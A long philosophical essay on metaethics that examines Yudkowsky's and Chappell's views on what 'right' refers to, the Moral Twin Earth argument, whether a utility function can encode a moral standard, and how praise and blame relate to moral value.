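Yudkowsky's murder pill seems to be further evidence of this difference, but it does not test whether two speakers use a word for the same thing. The pill would not make killing right, whereas vanilla might well stop being nice for Mary if a pill changed her palate. This contrast only shows whether the way a speaker applies a word to an imagined situation depends on her wishes in that situation. When Ann says "I might have been born in Rome", she is imagining herself in Rome, not whoever would be speaking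 there. "I" is therefore a rigid designator, but Ben still uses it to refer to Ben. Similarly, Mary might use "right" rigidly for the standard she actually has, and John for his. Both would then deny that a pill could make killing right, even though they had different standards.

### Chappell's diagnosis

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who discussed Yudkowsky's essays with him online, thought that Yudkowsky's theory was roughly of this kind. He summarised it as claiming that "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as love and friendship, and that it means this because the speaker desires those goods, or would desire them under some suitable idealisation.

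Desires appear only in the second claim, where they fix the reference of "right" without being part of its meaning. Murder would therefore still be wrong if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer. But he would then speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" would be true and would not contradict the actual Chappell's statement that murder is wrong.

Chappell saw an advantage in this. As he understands the theory, it would not be right to make people crave iron and then supply it, as the machine in Yudkowsky's example does.

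Chappell still rejected the theory, partly because it seems to rule out some real disagreements. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either's mind. They seem to disagree about what is right, but on this theory they use "right" to refer to different things. Chappell also thought it implausible that people could know a priori that their own fundamental values are right. He thought an adequately objective theory would not use our preferences even to fix what "right" refers to.

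One reader answered that people know their own values imperfectly, so they can be wrong about what is right. Two people who share the same values may also seem to disagree fundamentally because they have not yet worked those values out. This is a good answer in many ordinary cases, but Bob and Jane differ however much they learn. And even if Jane is unsure what her fundamental values are, she can be certain that they are the right ones, just as someone who has never measured the Paris stick can be certain that it is one metre long.

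Yudkowsky resisted the term "rigid designation" because he took it to mean that a word refers to something by its own power, whoever uses it. Several readers told him that philosophers use the term more modestly, for a word as a particular speaker uses it. Chappell explained that he used the term only to show how desires could help settle what morality is about without morality being about desires. Yudkowsky said this sounded good, but asked whether Chappell could say it without talking about words "referring" to things. He accepted that there is a story about how moral concepts came to move us, but was less happy with a story about how they came to pick out certain properties, which sounded to him like a story about how succession came to pick out the natural numbers.

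But mathematicians can write axioms that specify which numbers they mean, and nobody can do this for "right". Until somebody can, it is reasonable to ask what makes the word pick out one function and not a slightly different one. Chappell's answer mentions the speaker's desires.

Yudkowsky also denied that he was a relativist. In the discussion of *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a LessWrong post, he said that a relativist thinks it would be right to eat babies if we wanted to. He held that we should save babies because they should live and be happy, and that the fact that humans find this reason compelling does not help make it right. One critic accepted all this but still considered him a relativist, arguing that Yudkowsky had singled out one very specific computation because human brains happen to contain it, and that aliens could do the same with theirs.

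Another participant thought the dispute was largely about words, since Yudkowsky says "morality" where other relativists say "the morality that humans in fact have". This seems correct. The second wording has the advantage of leaving open whether all humans have the same morality. Finding that they do would be a real discovery, whereas the fact that only one function is called "morality" follows from how we chose to use the word.

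### Moral Twin Earth

Bob and Jane suggest a more general problem for the view that people with different standards mean different things by "right". In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons turned this problem into an argument against synthetic naturalism by adapting Putnam's story of Twin Earth. The rivers of Twin Earth hold XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. Visitors from Earth who analysed it would conclude that the local word "water" meant something different from their own.

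Moral Twin Earth is also much like Earth, and its people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to evaluate acts and decide what to do. But a different property governs their use of the words. Suppose that on Earth the property is described by a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, and on Moral Twin Earth by a theory that forbids some acts whatever their results. Suppose also that officials can prevent a riot that would kill five people, but only by hanging an innocent man. After long reflection, people on Earth say it is right to hang him, and people on Moral Twin Earth say it is not.

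If "right" worked like "water", we should think that the two planets were talking about different things. Their dispute over the hanging would be like a conversation in Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* (2008). Argle says that footballers may punch the ball and Bargle denies it, but Argle is thinking of Australian football and Bargle of soccer, so neither has contradicted the other. Horgan and Timmons think it is far more natural to say that the two planets disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons therefore conclude that "right" does not refer to whatever property governs its use.

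This is a problem for Boyd's account, on which causal mechanisms connect a moral word to a property. Väyrynen notes that Horgan and Timmons extended the argument to Jackson's moral functionalism in 2009. Jackson can reply that "right" gets its meaning from *mature* folk morality, and that the two planets might reach the same one after enough debate. But Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that the planets never will. Robinson finds a similar problem among people on Earth, who often refuse to give up their firmest moral opinions even when a shared principle counts against them. Like Hatzimoysis, he asks what would make a mature consensus genuine, and he adds that Jackson would have to show that ordinary speakers are already committed to the answer.

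Defenders of a single fixed standard face the same objection. If "right" names one function on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth, people on both planets may be correct about the hanging, each in their own language. Fixing a single moral standard doesn't prevent this, because the twins' word has its own single standard.

Yudkowsky accepts this sort of conclusion. He invented the Babyeaters, aliens who eat most of their children and think that they ought to. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he says that a computer that translates their word as "morality" has made a mistake. With a better translation, humans and Babyeaters would agree about what is moral and what is "babyeating".

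Another participant replied that one could say the same about the Spanish. Perhaps *ética* means honouring family duties, not ethics, and Spaniards would agree with us about ethics if we translated them properly. The participant also imagined defenders of slavery saying that abolitionists were talking about "abolitionism" rather than morality. Both suggestions are absurd, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to treat the Babyeaters differently. He could say that Spaniards have the same kind of brain as we do and would probably agree with us in the end. This is sensible, but it means that we often cannot tell from a conversation whether we disagree with someone or have mistranslated them, because that depends on what both of us would think after hearing every argument.

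Relativists face the same problem. If Finlay's speakers have different ends in mind, or Copp's societies have different justified codes, they seem to be making claims about different things rather than disagreeing.

### How much the intuition is worth

Some critics reply that if such different properties governed moral talk on the two planets, their inhabitants would probably also differ in their feelings and institutions, and we might feel less sure that their words served the same purpose. Hill examines a version of this reply that he draws from David Brink. He argues that the two planets need not differ in these ways, and that their inhabitants would still seem to disagree.

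Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts that most people would have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what "right" means. Visitors to Putnam's planet use their own word when they refuse to call XYZ "water", so their refusal may be evidence about what that word means. But the intuition about Moral Twin Earth is a judgment about how our word relates to one in a language that none of us speaks. Someone can use "elm" competently without being able to tell which word in an imaginary language means the same. Children learn "right" and "wrong" early, so learning these words is unlikely to require the skills of a field linguist.

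Dowell thinks we should choose a theory of meaning as we choose a theory in biology, by how well it explains what we observe, which in this case is how people manage to communicate and coordinate with words. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school and has learned many of them from a single encounter, so being competent with a word cannot require much.

This strong reply helps naturalists, but Dowell also doubts that Putnam's original intuitions are worth much, since blind and sighted children learn to recognise water in different ways and can still talk to each other about it. If she is right, Yudkowsky's pill is weaker evidence than it seemed, because it too relies on our judgment about how a word applies in an imagined situation.

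Other philosophers accept the intuition and try to explain it by reference magnetism, as David Lewis's followers call it. Everything we have called "green" is also "green and first seen before 2100, or blue and not seen before then", yet we mean green. On Lewis's view, this is because green is the more natural property, and a word tends to refer to the more natural of the properties that fit its use. Mark van Roojen (2006) applied this idea to morality. Suppose that the consequentialist property fits 95 percent of moral verdicts on Earth and 85 percent on Moral Twin Earth, while its rival fits 85 percent on Earth and 95 percent on Moral Twin Earth. If the consequentialist property is natural enough, both planets' moral words may refer to it, despite the worse fit on Moral Twin Earth. The people of the two planets then really disagree, and those on Moral Twin Earth are wrong in 15 percent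 of their verdicts.

We would need some reason to think that any moral property is natural in this sense. Physicists would hardly count one among the world's basic properties, though van Roojen suggests that different subjects may have different magnets. Magnetism also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view, because his function has about a thousand items and no short description. If magnetism helped fix what "right" refers to, the word would be more likely to refer to something simple, such as total happiness, which he thinks leaves out much of what we value.

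### Disagreeing without contradicting

Horgan and Timmons note that two communities disagree and infer that they mean the same thing by "right". R. M. Hare had already made this kind of inference about a missionary and a cannibal who both say "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013) examine it in *Disagreement and the Semantics* and argue that people can disagree about how to use a word, and that such a disagreement may matter a great deal when the word guides what they do. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow specifically defend analytic naturalism, arguing that disagreements between communities raise no special problem for it.

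Some disagreements do not involve contradictory claims. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything false. The two planets could disagree in a similar way. If their officials had to deal with the same prisoner, one side could not hang him while the other spared him. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related point that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew all the truths about what is right, and all the truths about what is "right" in the local sense, would still have to decide which set of truths to consult.

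The example of Cody and Sally comes from Khoo and Knobe's *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, which tested whether people think that a moral disagreement requires somebody to be wrong. Khoo and Knobe recruited 248 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. In the story, Dylan tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim overhears him and says "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Depending on the version, Sam was a fellow student of Jim's, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. Some participants were asked whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect. The others were asked whether Jim could reject what Sam had said, which was the study's measure of disagreement.

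When the speakers came from very different backgrounds, participants tended to answer that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. Finlay (2017) reports that findings like this have shifted the burden of explanation to those who think that all moral claims answer to one standard. But this experiment had only about forty people for each combination of story and question, and 74 per cent of participants were men. It also did not test Moral Twin Earth itself, because nobody told the participants that different properties governed the speakers' words.

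Khoo and Knobe based their design on a study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), whose results bear more directly on how many standards there are. Participants tended to agree that one speaker must be wrong when both were American students, and to disagree when one was an extraterrestrial. When one came from a traditional warrior culture in the Amazon, participants' answers were near the midpoint of the scale. The answers about extraterrestrials match what Yudkowsky would say about Babyeaters. But he thinks nearly all humans share one function, so he should expect people to treat the warrior like the student. A relativist who assigns a standard to each culture can explain the midpoint answers more easily.

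This is not decisive, because people's answers depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what their words mean. Khoo and Knobe make this point with the word "here". Suppose one person says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and someone elsewhere says that the speed of light here is different. Whether we think one of them must be wrong depends on whether we know that light travels at the same speed in both places. Similarly, a participant might use "wrong" for a function that all humans share and still give a middling answer about the warrior, because she does not know that he shares it.

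## Whether a utility function can encode a moral standard

The 2011 commenter described the moral standard as a utility function over states of the universe. This is a stronger claim than saying that "moral" names a standard. The Ten Commandments are also a standard, but they do not assign numbers to outcomes that we can multiply by probabilities and add up. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when such numbers exist.

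### Four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Resting the horse was a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance that the load would arrive on time and a 70 per cent chance that it would be late. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N, and likewise for indifference.
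3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p such that it is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still prefers L after we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, some function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value. We can apply the theorem to a standard by reading "prefers" as "ranks higher".

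The scores come from comparing lotteries. Under the standard that condemned cruelty, the best outcome, in which the horse was unhurt and the load on time, scored 10, and the whipping scored 0. To score a late load, we find the lottery between these two outcomes that is exactly as good as a late load for certain. If that lottery has an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the whipping, the late load scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

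The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Here is the same standard on three scales.

| | Original scores | Doubled, plus 20 | Minus 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse unhurt, load on time | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Horse unhurt, load late | 8 | 36 | −1 |
| Carter whips the horse, load on time | 0 | 20 | −9 |
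| Expected value of resting the horse | 8.6 | 37.2 | −0.4 |

Resting the horse scores higher than whipping it on every scale, so "resting the horse raises the value" is meaningful if it means that the value is higher than it would have been after a whipping. The size of the increase is not meaningful, because it is 8.6 on two scales and 17.2 on the other. The best outcome is "twice as good" as the whipping only on the middle scale, and a late load scores below zero only on the last. Ratios of differences are the same on all three scales. For example, the drop from a late load to a whipping is always four times the drop from a punctual load to a late one.

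Strictly speaking, "moral" could name only a family of utility functions that differ in their units and zero point. This is a small correction, because the functions express the same standard, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature. But it means we can discover only how murder compares with other things, not its absolute moral score.

The utility function in the theorem represents preferences that an agent already has, whatever they are. Clippy satisfies the four axioms by always preferring the lottery with the higher expected number of paperclips, while a morally admirable person may not satisfy them.

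### What people would maximise if they were rational

In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a version with smaller sums in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
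| | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second choice | C: 33% chance of 2,500, 67% chance of nothing | 83% |
| | D: 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of nothing | 17% |

The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and by independence this should make no difference. If we give "nothing" a utility of 0, anyone who prefers B has

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

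which simplifies to 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). Anyone who prefers C has 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400). No function satisfies both inequalities, so there is no utility function whose expected value these people are maximising.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) tested the finding on a larger sample, repeating 17 of the original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between problems replicated, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. In every country, people gave extra weight to certain outcomes, which is what makes B so popular. Expected utility theory accounted for only about 44 per cent of the choices.

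People don't seem to break the axiom simply because they are bad at arithmetic, either. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, tested about 1,800 people and found such violations more often among those with greater numerical ability. But individuals were less consistent than the averages suggest. According to Ruggeri and colleagues, nobody in that study showed all nine patterns tested, and the most common number of patterns per person was two.

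The commenter allowed for irrational agents by saying that an agent's pointer leads to the function it *would* maximise if it were rational. For someone who chooses B and C, there are at least two such functions, because she could become consistent by switching either from B to A or from C to D. The statistician Leonard Savage found that he had made Allais's choices himself. After rewriting the options as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, he kept his first choice and changed the second, but someone else could look at the same tickets and change the first.

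The difference can be moral. Suppose the numbers are lives saved in a disaster, not pounds. A rescuer who values every life equally should choose A, which saves 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 = 2,409 people on average, and for the same reason she should choose C. If she stays with B because she can't bear the 1 per cent chance of saving nobody, the axioms require her to choose D and to value the last hundred lives at less than 73 average ones (since u(2,500) can exceed u(2,400) by at most one part in 33). The axioms don't determine whether she should value lives that way. She may also reply, as Allais did about money, that choosing B and C was not irrational, in which case no utility function over numbers of lives encodes her view of how to rescue people.

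A defender can say that a fully rational rescuer would satisfy the axioms and also see how much each life is worth. This may be true, but then "rational" already includes moral insight, so we cannot use it to explain which function is the moral one.

### Ann, Ben and the trigger

Agent-relative rules cause a different difficulty, which arises even when nobody has to take risks. Suppose that a warlord is going to have a prisoner shot, and that he lets Ann decide whether she or Ben will pull the trigger. The next day, with another prisoner, he gives the same choice to Ben. "Do not yourself kill" tells Ann to prefer "Ben kills one" to "Ann kills one". It tells Ben the opposite. If both are to obey the rule by maximising one function V, we need

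V(Ben kills one) > V(Ann kills one) and V(Ann kills one) > V(Ben kills one).

No choice of numbers makes V match the rule. If the two scores are equal, V permits Ann and Ben to do as they like, whereas the rule forbids each of them something. We could give each of them a separate function, but then there would be two standards.

One way out is to describe the outcomes more finely, by including who made the decision.

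| | Ann shoots | Ben shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Ann decides | 0 | 1 |
| Ben decides | 1 | 0 |

This is a single function, and anyone who maximises it obeys the rule. Ann and Ben no longer choose between the same two outcomes, so their aims can't conflict.

But the repair has consequences that many people would dislike. Suppose that if Ann refuses to shoot one prisoner, the warlord will have Ben shoot two. The rule still requires Ann to refuse, so the shared function has to score the history with two murders above the history with one. Because that score is the same for everyone, a bystander who hoped for the best outcome by this standard would have to hope that Ann refuses and two people die.

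Finer descriptions also make the axioms too easy to satisfy. We could make the Allais choices satisfy them by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 is worse than getting nothing from a long shot, because it involves regret, as it may well do for some people. But if we can always add such details, almost any behaviour will count as maximising something, and saying that a moral rule has a utility function will mean little. We need to limit which details count, and deciding that two histories differ in a way that matters is itself a moral judgment.

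### Rankings for every theory

Consequentializing a moral theory means recasting it as a form of consequentialism. *Structures of normative theories* (Dreier 1993) describes doing this by building whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory into the act's consequences. A theory that forbids breaking promises, for example, becomes one on which a broken promise is a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies this method to the view that we should keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The new theory ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one. It gives the same verdicts, but lying is now wrong because of how its outcome ranks, not because God forbids it.

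Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the recipe works for any plausible moral theory. Consequentializing is attractive because it can seem perverse to choose a worse outcome when a better one is available, and a consequentialized theory never requires this. Utilitarianism never requires it either, but it permits killing an innocent person to produce slightly more total pleasure. A theory that ranks outcomes differently can forbid that killing.

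To handle rules like Ann's, consequentializers usually let the ranking of outcomes vary with the person who uses it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a good reason to prefer the outcome in which Bert and Carl break theirs. A bystander has no such reason, so Abe should rank the outcomes differently from the bystander.

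Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that the recipe has limits if it has to produce a single ranking. He treats a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent and a finite set of possible worlds that the agent could bring about, and says which of them it would be right to choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right choices are always those at the top. Brown shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

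1. Agent neutrality: if two agents have the same options, the same ones are right for both.
2. No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
3. Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

The rule "Do not yourself kill" fails the first condition. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights may fail the second if people sometimes cannot avoid violating one right or another, because every option would then be wrong. A ranking of finitely many options can't make them all wrong, because at least one must rank highest.

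Brown gives an example of a theory that fails the third condition. It permits any act that produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. Suppose the available acts are worth 100, 80 and 120. The cut-off is 0.8 × 120 = 96, so the act worth 100 is right and the act worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the act worth 120 with one worth 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the acts worth 100 and 80 are both right. But if we always had to choose the highest-ranked act, a ranking that placed the act worth 100 above the act worth 80 would never make the act worth 80 right when the act worth 100 was available.

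Many people hold moral views that no single ranking can represent. You may think you are free either to take your last aspirin for your own severe headache or to give it to a stranger with a mild one. A complete ranking permits both only if they tie. If the stranger's headache then gets slightly worse, giving the aspirin away becomes slightly better, which breaks the tie, and the ranking requires you to give it. Most of us think you would still be free to choose. Some consequentializers therefore use two rankings and permit an act unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

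Brown argues that consequentialism is not an empty theory even if "the good" is by definition whatever we ought to maximise. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" to name the substance that burning releases. "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" sounds like a tautology, yet it is false, because there is no such substance. "The thing we ought to maximise ought to be maximised" is likewise true only if there is exactly one such thing. Defining the moral standard as the function we ought to maximise raises the same problem, because even a good definition can't guarantee that exactly one such function exists.

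Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and an agent instead of worlds. Ann and Ben can then maximise the same thing, since each gives a low score to being the killer, just as two runners can both aim to win the same race. He objects that a theory that fits one ranking of such pairs fits many. Adding 100 to the score of every pair in which Ann is the agent would not change how Ann or Ben acts, because neither ever has to choose between being Ann and being Ben. So it is false that they should maximise exactly one ranking.

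This objection seems to me weaker than the others. The different rankings all have the same implications for what anyone should do, so choosing among them matters little more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Also, a function V(w, i), which scores a world w for an agent i, is not relativist in the way Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Its scores depend on who is acting but not on what that person values, so a pill that made Ann want to kill would not change the scores for her. A defender of a single standard could therefore accept agent-relative rules by giving up the claim that the standard scores only states of the universe.

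Other philosophers think even this concession may be unnecessary. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, against Brown and Portmore, that agent-neutral value is logically consistent with rules like Ann's. Dougherty (2011) denies in *Agent-neutral deontology* that moral rules against certain kinds of act have to be agent-relative.

A theory that meets all three of Brown's conditions still lacks a utility function, because he leaves out risk for simplicity. If a punctual load ranks above a late load, and a late load above a whipping, scores of 10, 8 and 0 fit the ranking as well as scores of 10, 1 and 0. But the two sets of scores disagree when the carter has to choose between a certain late load and a lottery with equal chances of a punctual load and a whipping. The lottery is worth 5 on both sets, so it is worse than the late load on the first set and better on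 the second. To turn its ranking into a utility function, a moral theory also has to settle how bad a small chance of doing something terrible is.

Absolute prohibitions are hard to encode in a utility function. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how to recast an absolute rule against lying, roughly, by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Minus infinity multiplied by 0.01 or by 0.99 is still minus infinity, so an agent who used such scores would think a remark with a 1 per cent chance of being a lie exactly as bad as one with a 99 per cent chance, and might never speak. If we instead rank lying below everything else without giving it a number, we break the continuity axiom, because even the smallest chance of a lie would not be worth taking for a lesser good. Either way, the result is not a utility function of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

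### Multiplying and dividing

Finally, moral reasoning may not lead to any particular utility function. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai complained that we have no method of proof in ethics, so the conclusions we reach may depend on the order in which we hear the arguments. As an example, Dai linked to an essay in which Yudkowsky tells readers to multiply the value of one life by the number of lives at stake, and to one of his own posts that reasons in the opposite direction.

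Suppose that a woman would pay £1,000 to save one child in front of her and £2,000 to save a thousand children abroad. Multiplying from the one child implies that she should be willing to pay £1,000,000 for the thousand. If she instead divides the £2,000 by a thousand, each child is worth £2 to her, and £1,000 is far too much to pay for the child in front of her. Either argument would make her inconsistent values consistent, but, as with the Allais choices, the axioms don't determine which one she should follow. If she is persuaded by whichever argument she hears first, there may be no fact about which utility function she was trying to maximise.

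One reader objected that ethics has valid proofs. If every lie is wrong and a statement would be a lie, then making it would be wrong, whatever anyone's mood. Another replied that we reject the premise when the conclusion is bad enough, as when a lie would keep nuclear launch codes from a terrorist. We can't consistently hold both that every lie is wrong and that this one wouldn't be, but logic doesn't determine which belief to give up.

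Yudkowsky answered that our reasons for acting have an "effective" description, roughly one precise enough to apply without relying on our own unexplained feelings. Dai could not see how to understand this. If it meant only that an algorithm could describe how people think about morality, it was true but uninformative, since the same is true of literary criticism. If it meant that these reasons were the unknown axioms of a consistent logical system, it went well beyond what anyone knew. He also asked what procedure would turn moral arguments and reasons for acting into a utility function. This is a good question, because the woman with the £1,000 has all her reasons in front of her and still needs a rule for combining them into one set of scores.

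The best reply to Dai is RobbBB's comparison with the Pythagoreans. He thought they probably also reached different answers in different moods, but that their unreasonableness could not affect the numbers themselves. He was not surprised that ethics has made less progress since, because natural numbers are among the simplest things we can think about and human preferences among the most complicated. Another reader pointed out that we can know a closed box contains a note with a number on it even if we have no way to find out the number.

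Dai still thought that careful reasoning about morality might turn out to be impossible. When RobbBB asked for another subject where this might be so, Dai gave a mathematical example, the question of which sets really exist. Large cardinals, for instance, are infinities so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist (assuming those axioms are consistent).

Set theory is a good example because nobody thinks set theorists are careless. When mathematicians wrote down axioms for arithmetic, almost everyone recognised the numbers they had been using all along. Mathematicians have not reached the same agreement about which further axioms to adopt for sets, and some philosophers of mathematics think our concept of a set leaves the matter open. The Pythagorean example therefore shows that a confused subject can have determinate answers, but not that ethics is such a subject.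 The closed box example does not show this either, since the box may contain several notes with different numbers on them. Someone who thinks "moral" names one function needs a reason to believe that the woman who multiplies and the woman who divides would eventually agree.

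## What it means for praise and blame to raise the standard's value

If "moral" names a utility function, that function scores the results of everything we do, including what we say to each other about right and wrong. The 2011 commenter wrote that "praise and blame, correctly applied, increases the output of the moral utility function". The commenter called this analytic, or true by definition, and concluded that we would not be doing the most moral thing if we did not praise and blame in this way.

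The opponent in the exchange had argued that moral objectivism is the better theory because it explains praise and blame "as something other than a mistake". The argument was brief, but the vanilla example suggests how it might go. If John blamed Mary for liking vanilla, he would be mistaken, because no fact about vanilla counts against her. If cruelty were also a matter of taste, blaming a cruel man would be the same mistake. But blaming him plainly isn't a mistake, so cruelty is not a matter of taste. The opponent added that objectivism also works better in practice, because it allows some successful persuasion, which is better than none.

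A relativist can resist the main argument. A French policeman is right to fine someone for driving on the left in Paris, even though no traffic law applies to everyone. Likewise, blame may need a standard that applies to the person we blame, but it doesn't follow that the standard must apply to everyone.

A little evidence supports the practical claim. In *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin described an experiment in which a canvasser asked passers-by to give to charity. Some first heard a question suggesting that certain things are simply right or wrong wherever you come from. They were about twice as likely to give as people who heard a relativist question or no question. But this is a single study of a brief prompt, and even if believing in moral realism makes people more generous, that doesn't show that the belief is true.

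The commenter agreed that praise and blame are not a mistake, but for a different reason. An alien that maximises another function has not made an error, so blame cannot point one out. The commenter instead treated blame as an act that can have good results. This replaces the question of whether a reproach is true with the question of whether it does good, and the answer to one does not settle the other.

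### Correct blame and useful blame

Suppose that Tom drives past a neighbour whose car is stuck in the snow, and she is considering whether to blame him. On the moral standard, his stopping to help next time would score 10 and his driving past would score 0. If she says nothing, there is a 0.5 chance that he will stop. Blaming him would cause distress that lowers the score by 1, and he might take it to heart or become defiant. Having a quiet word with him instead would lower the score by only 0.2.

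| What happens | Cost | Chance that Tom stops next time | Expected value | Gain over saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| She blames him and he takes it to heart | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 1 |
| She blames him and he becomes defiant | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | −2 |
| She has a quiet word | 0.2 | 0.65 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

"Correctly applied" might mean "applied so as to raise the value", which would make the commenter's claim a tautology, like the claim that medicine prescribed so as to cure the patient cures the patient. Blame would then be correct if Tom takes it to heart and incorrect if he becomes defiant, but the neighbour cannot learn from the claim which will happen.

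Strangely, this reading also makes it correct to blame some innocent people. Suppose she accuses Tom's lodger, who was in bed at the time, and the scandal frightens everyone on the street into stopping for stranded drivers. If the benefit outweighs the lodger's distress, she has applied blame correctly.

"Correctly applied" might instead mean "directed at people who have done wrong". This is closer to how we usually speak, and it excludes the lodger. Tom did drive past, so blaming him is correct however he reacts. But blaming him lowers the value by 2 if he becomes defiant and raises it by 1 if he doesn't. The claim that correct blame raises the value is therefore now a causal claim, and it is false of correct blame in general. If the probability that Tom becomes defiant is q, the expected gain from blaming him is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q, so blaming him is better than saying nothing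 only if q is below one third. The neighbour might estimate q from how Tom took criticism in the past, but she could not work it out from the meaning of "moral".

The commenter also claims that failing to praise and blame correctly means failing to do the most moral thing, which needs something stronger still. Even if Tom would take the blame to heart, a quiet word is better by 0.3. So a neighbour who blames him fails to do the most moral thing, even though the blame would raise the value. We could take "correctly applied" to mean "applied in whatever way raises the value most", but then the claim is only that people who do not do the best thing do not do the best thing. It also assumes that the best thing always involves some praise or blame, when sometimes it may be better to say nothing and help Tom fit snow tyres.

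A defender might try to secure the link by making the standard itself value deserved blame. Another commenter thought it "terminally good to punish the evil and reward the just", meaning good apart from any further effects. Suppose that the standard adds 3 whenever a wrongdoer gets the blame he deserves. Blaming Tom is now worth 1 more than silence even if he becomes defiant, because 3 − 2 = 1. The standard's scores imply that deserved blame adds something, but not that it raises the total. If Tom is so defiant that the chance of his stopping falls to 0.2, the other effects of blaming him lower the total by 1 + 3 = 4, and the blame itself adds only 3. Many people also deny that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer blame, and a defender cannot settle this dispute by choosing a standard that includes the extra 3.

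Some commenters preferred to connect goodness with praise directly. The opponent said that good acts are, by definition, acts that should be praised. Somebody objected that a hypnotist could make everyone praise murder without making murder good. The opponent replied that the definition concerns the acts we *should* praise, not the ones we happen to praise, and that nobody can change this kind of relationship "by re-arranging atoms".

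This is a fair reply, but it makes the definition less useful. When the objector asked for a rule for which acts we should praise, the opponent had none to offer. Another reader pointed out that praising someone is an act, like giving them chocolate, and that it would be silly to call dieting "chocolateworthy" if the chocolate would break the diet. "Praiseworthy" can mean that an act was good or that praising it would do good. An act can be praiseworthy in only the first sense, for instance if the person who did it is already conceited and praise would make them more so.

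### Praise as one more act

Utilitarians noticed this difference long before the exchange. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian deciding what to praise should consider how useful the praise would be, rather than how useful the quality is. Self-love may be necessary to society, but people have plenty of it without encouragement, so there is no need to praise it as a virtue.

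The philosopher J. J. C. Smart applied similar reasoning to blame in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). He imagines a schoolboy, Tommy, who has not done his homework. Scolding Tommy may make him work if he is lazy, but there is no point if he is too stupid to do the homework. In either case the teacher can give the homework a bad mark. Smart calls this dispraise and compares it to saying that somebody is not good-looking. Blame also implies that Tommy is responsible, which for Smart means roughly that threats and promises could influence him.

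Smart's distinction helps clarify the commenter's claim. A low score from the moral function is a kind of dispraise, because it grades what Tom did and would be just as low if nobody ever mentioned his action. Blaming Tom is a separate act with its own score. The function can therefore rank driving past below stopping and also rank blaming Tom for it below saying nothing.

Alastair Norcross, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, defends a recent version of the consequentialist view. He holds that only the comparative value of an act's consequences bears directly on how good the act was. He thinks blameworthiness matters derivatively, because we can compare practices of praising and blaming and have reason to encourage the ones with better results. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross replies to Elinor Mason, who thinks that blame has to be a fitting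 response to the quality of a person's will.

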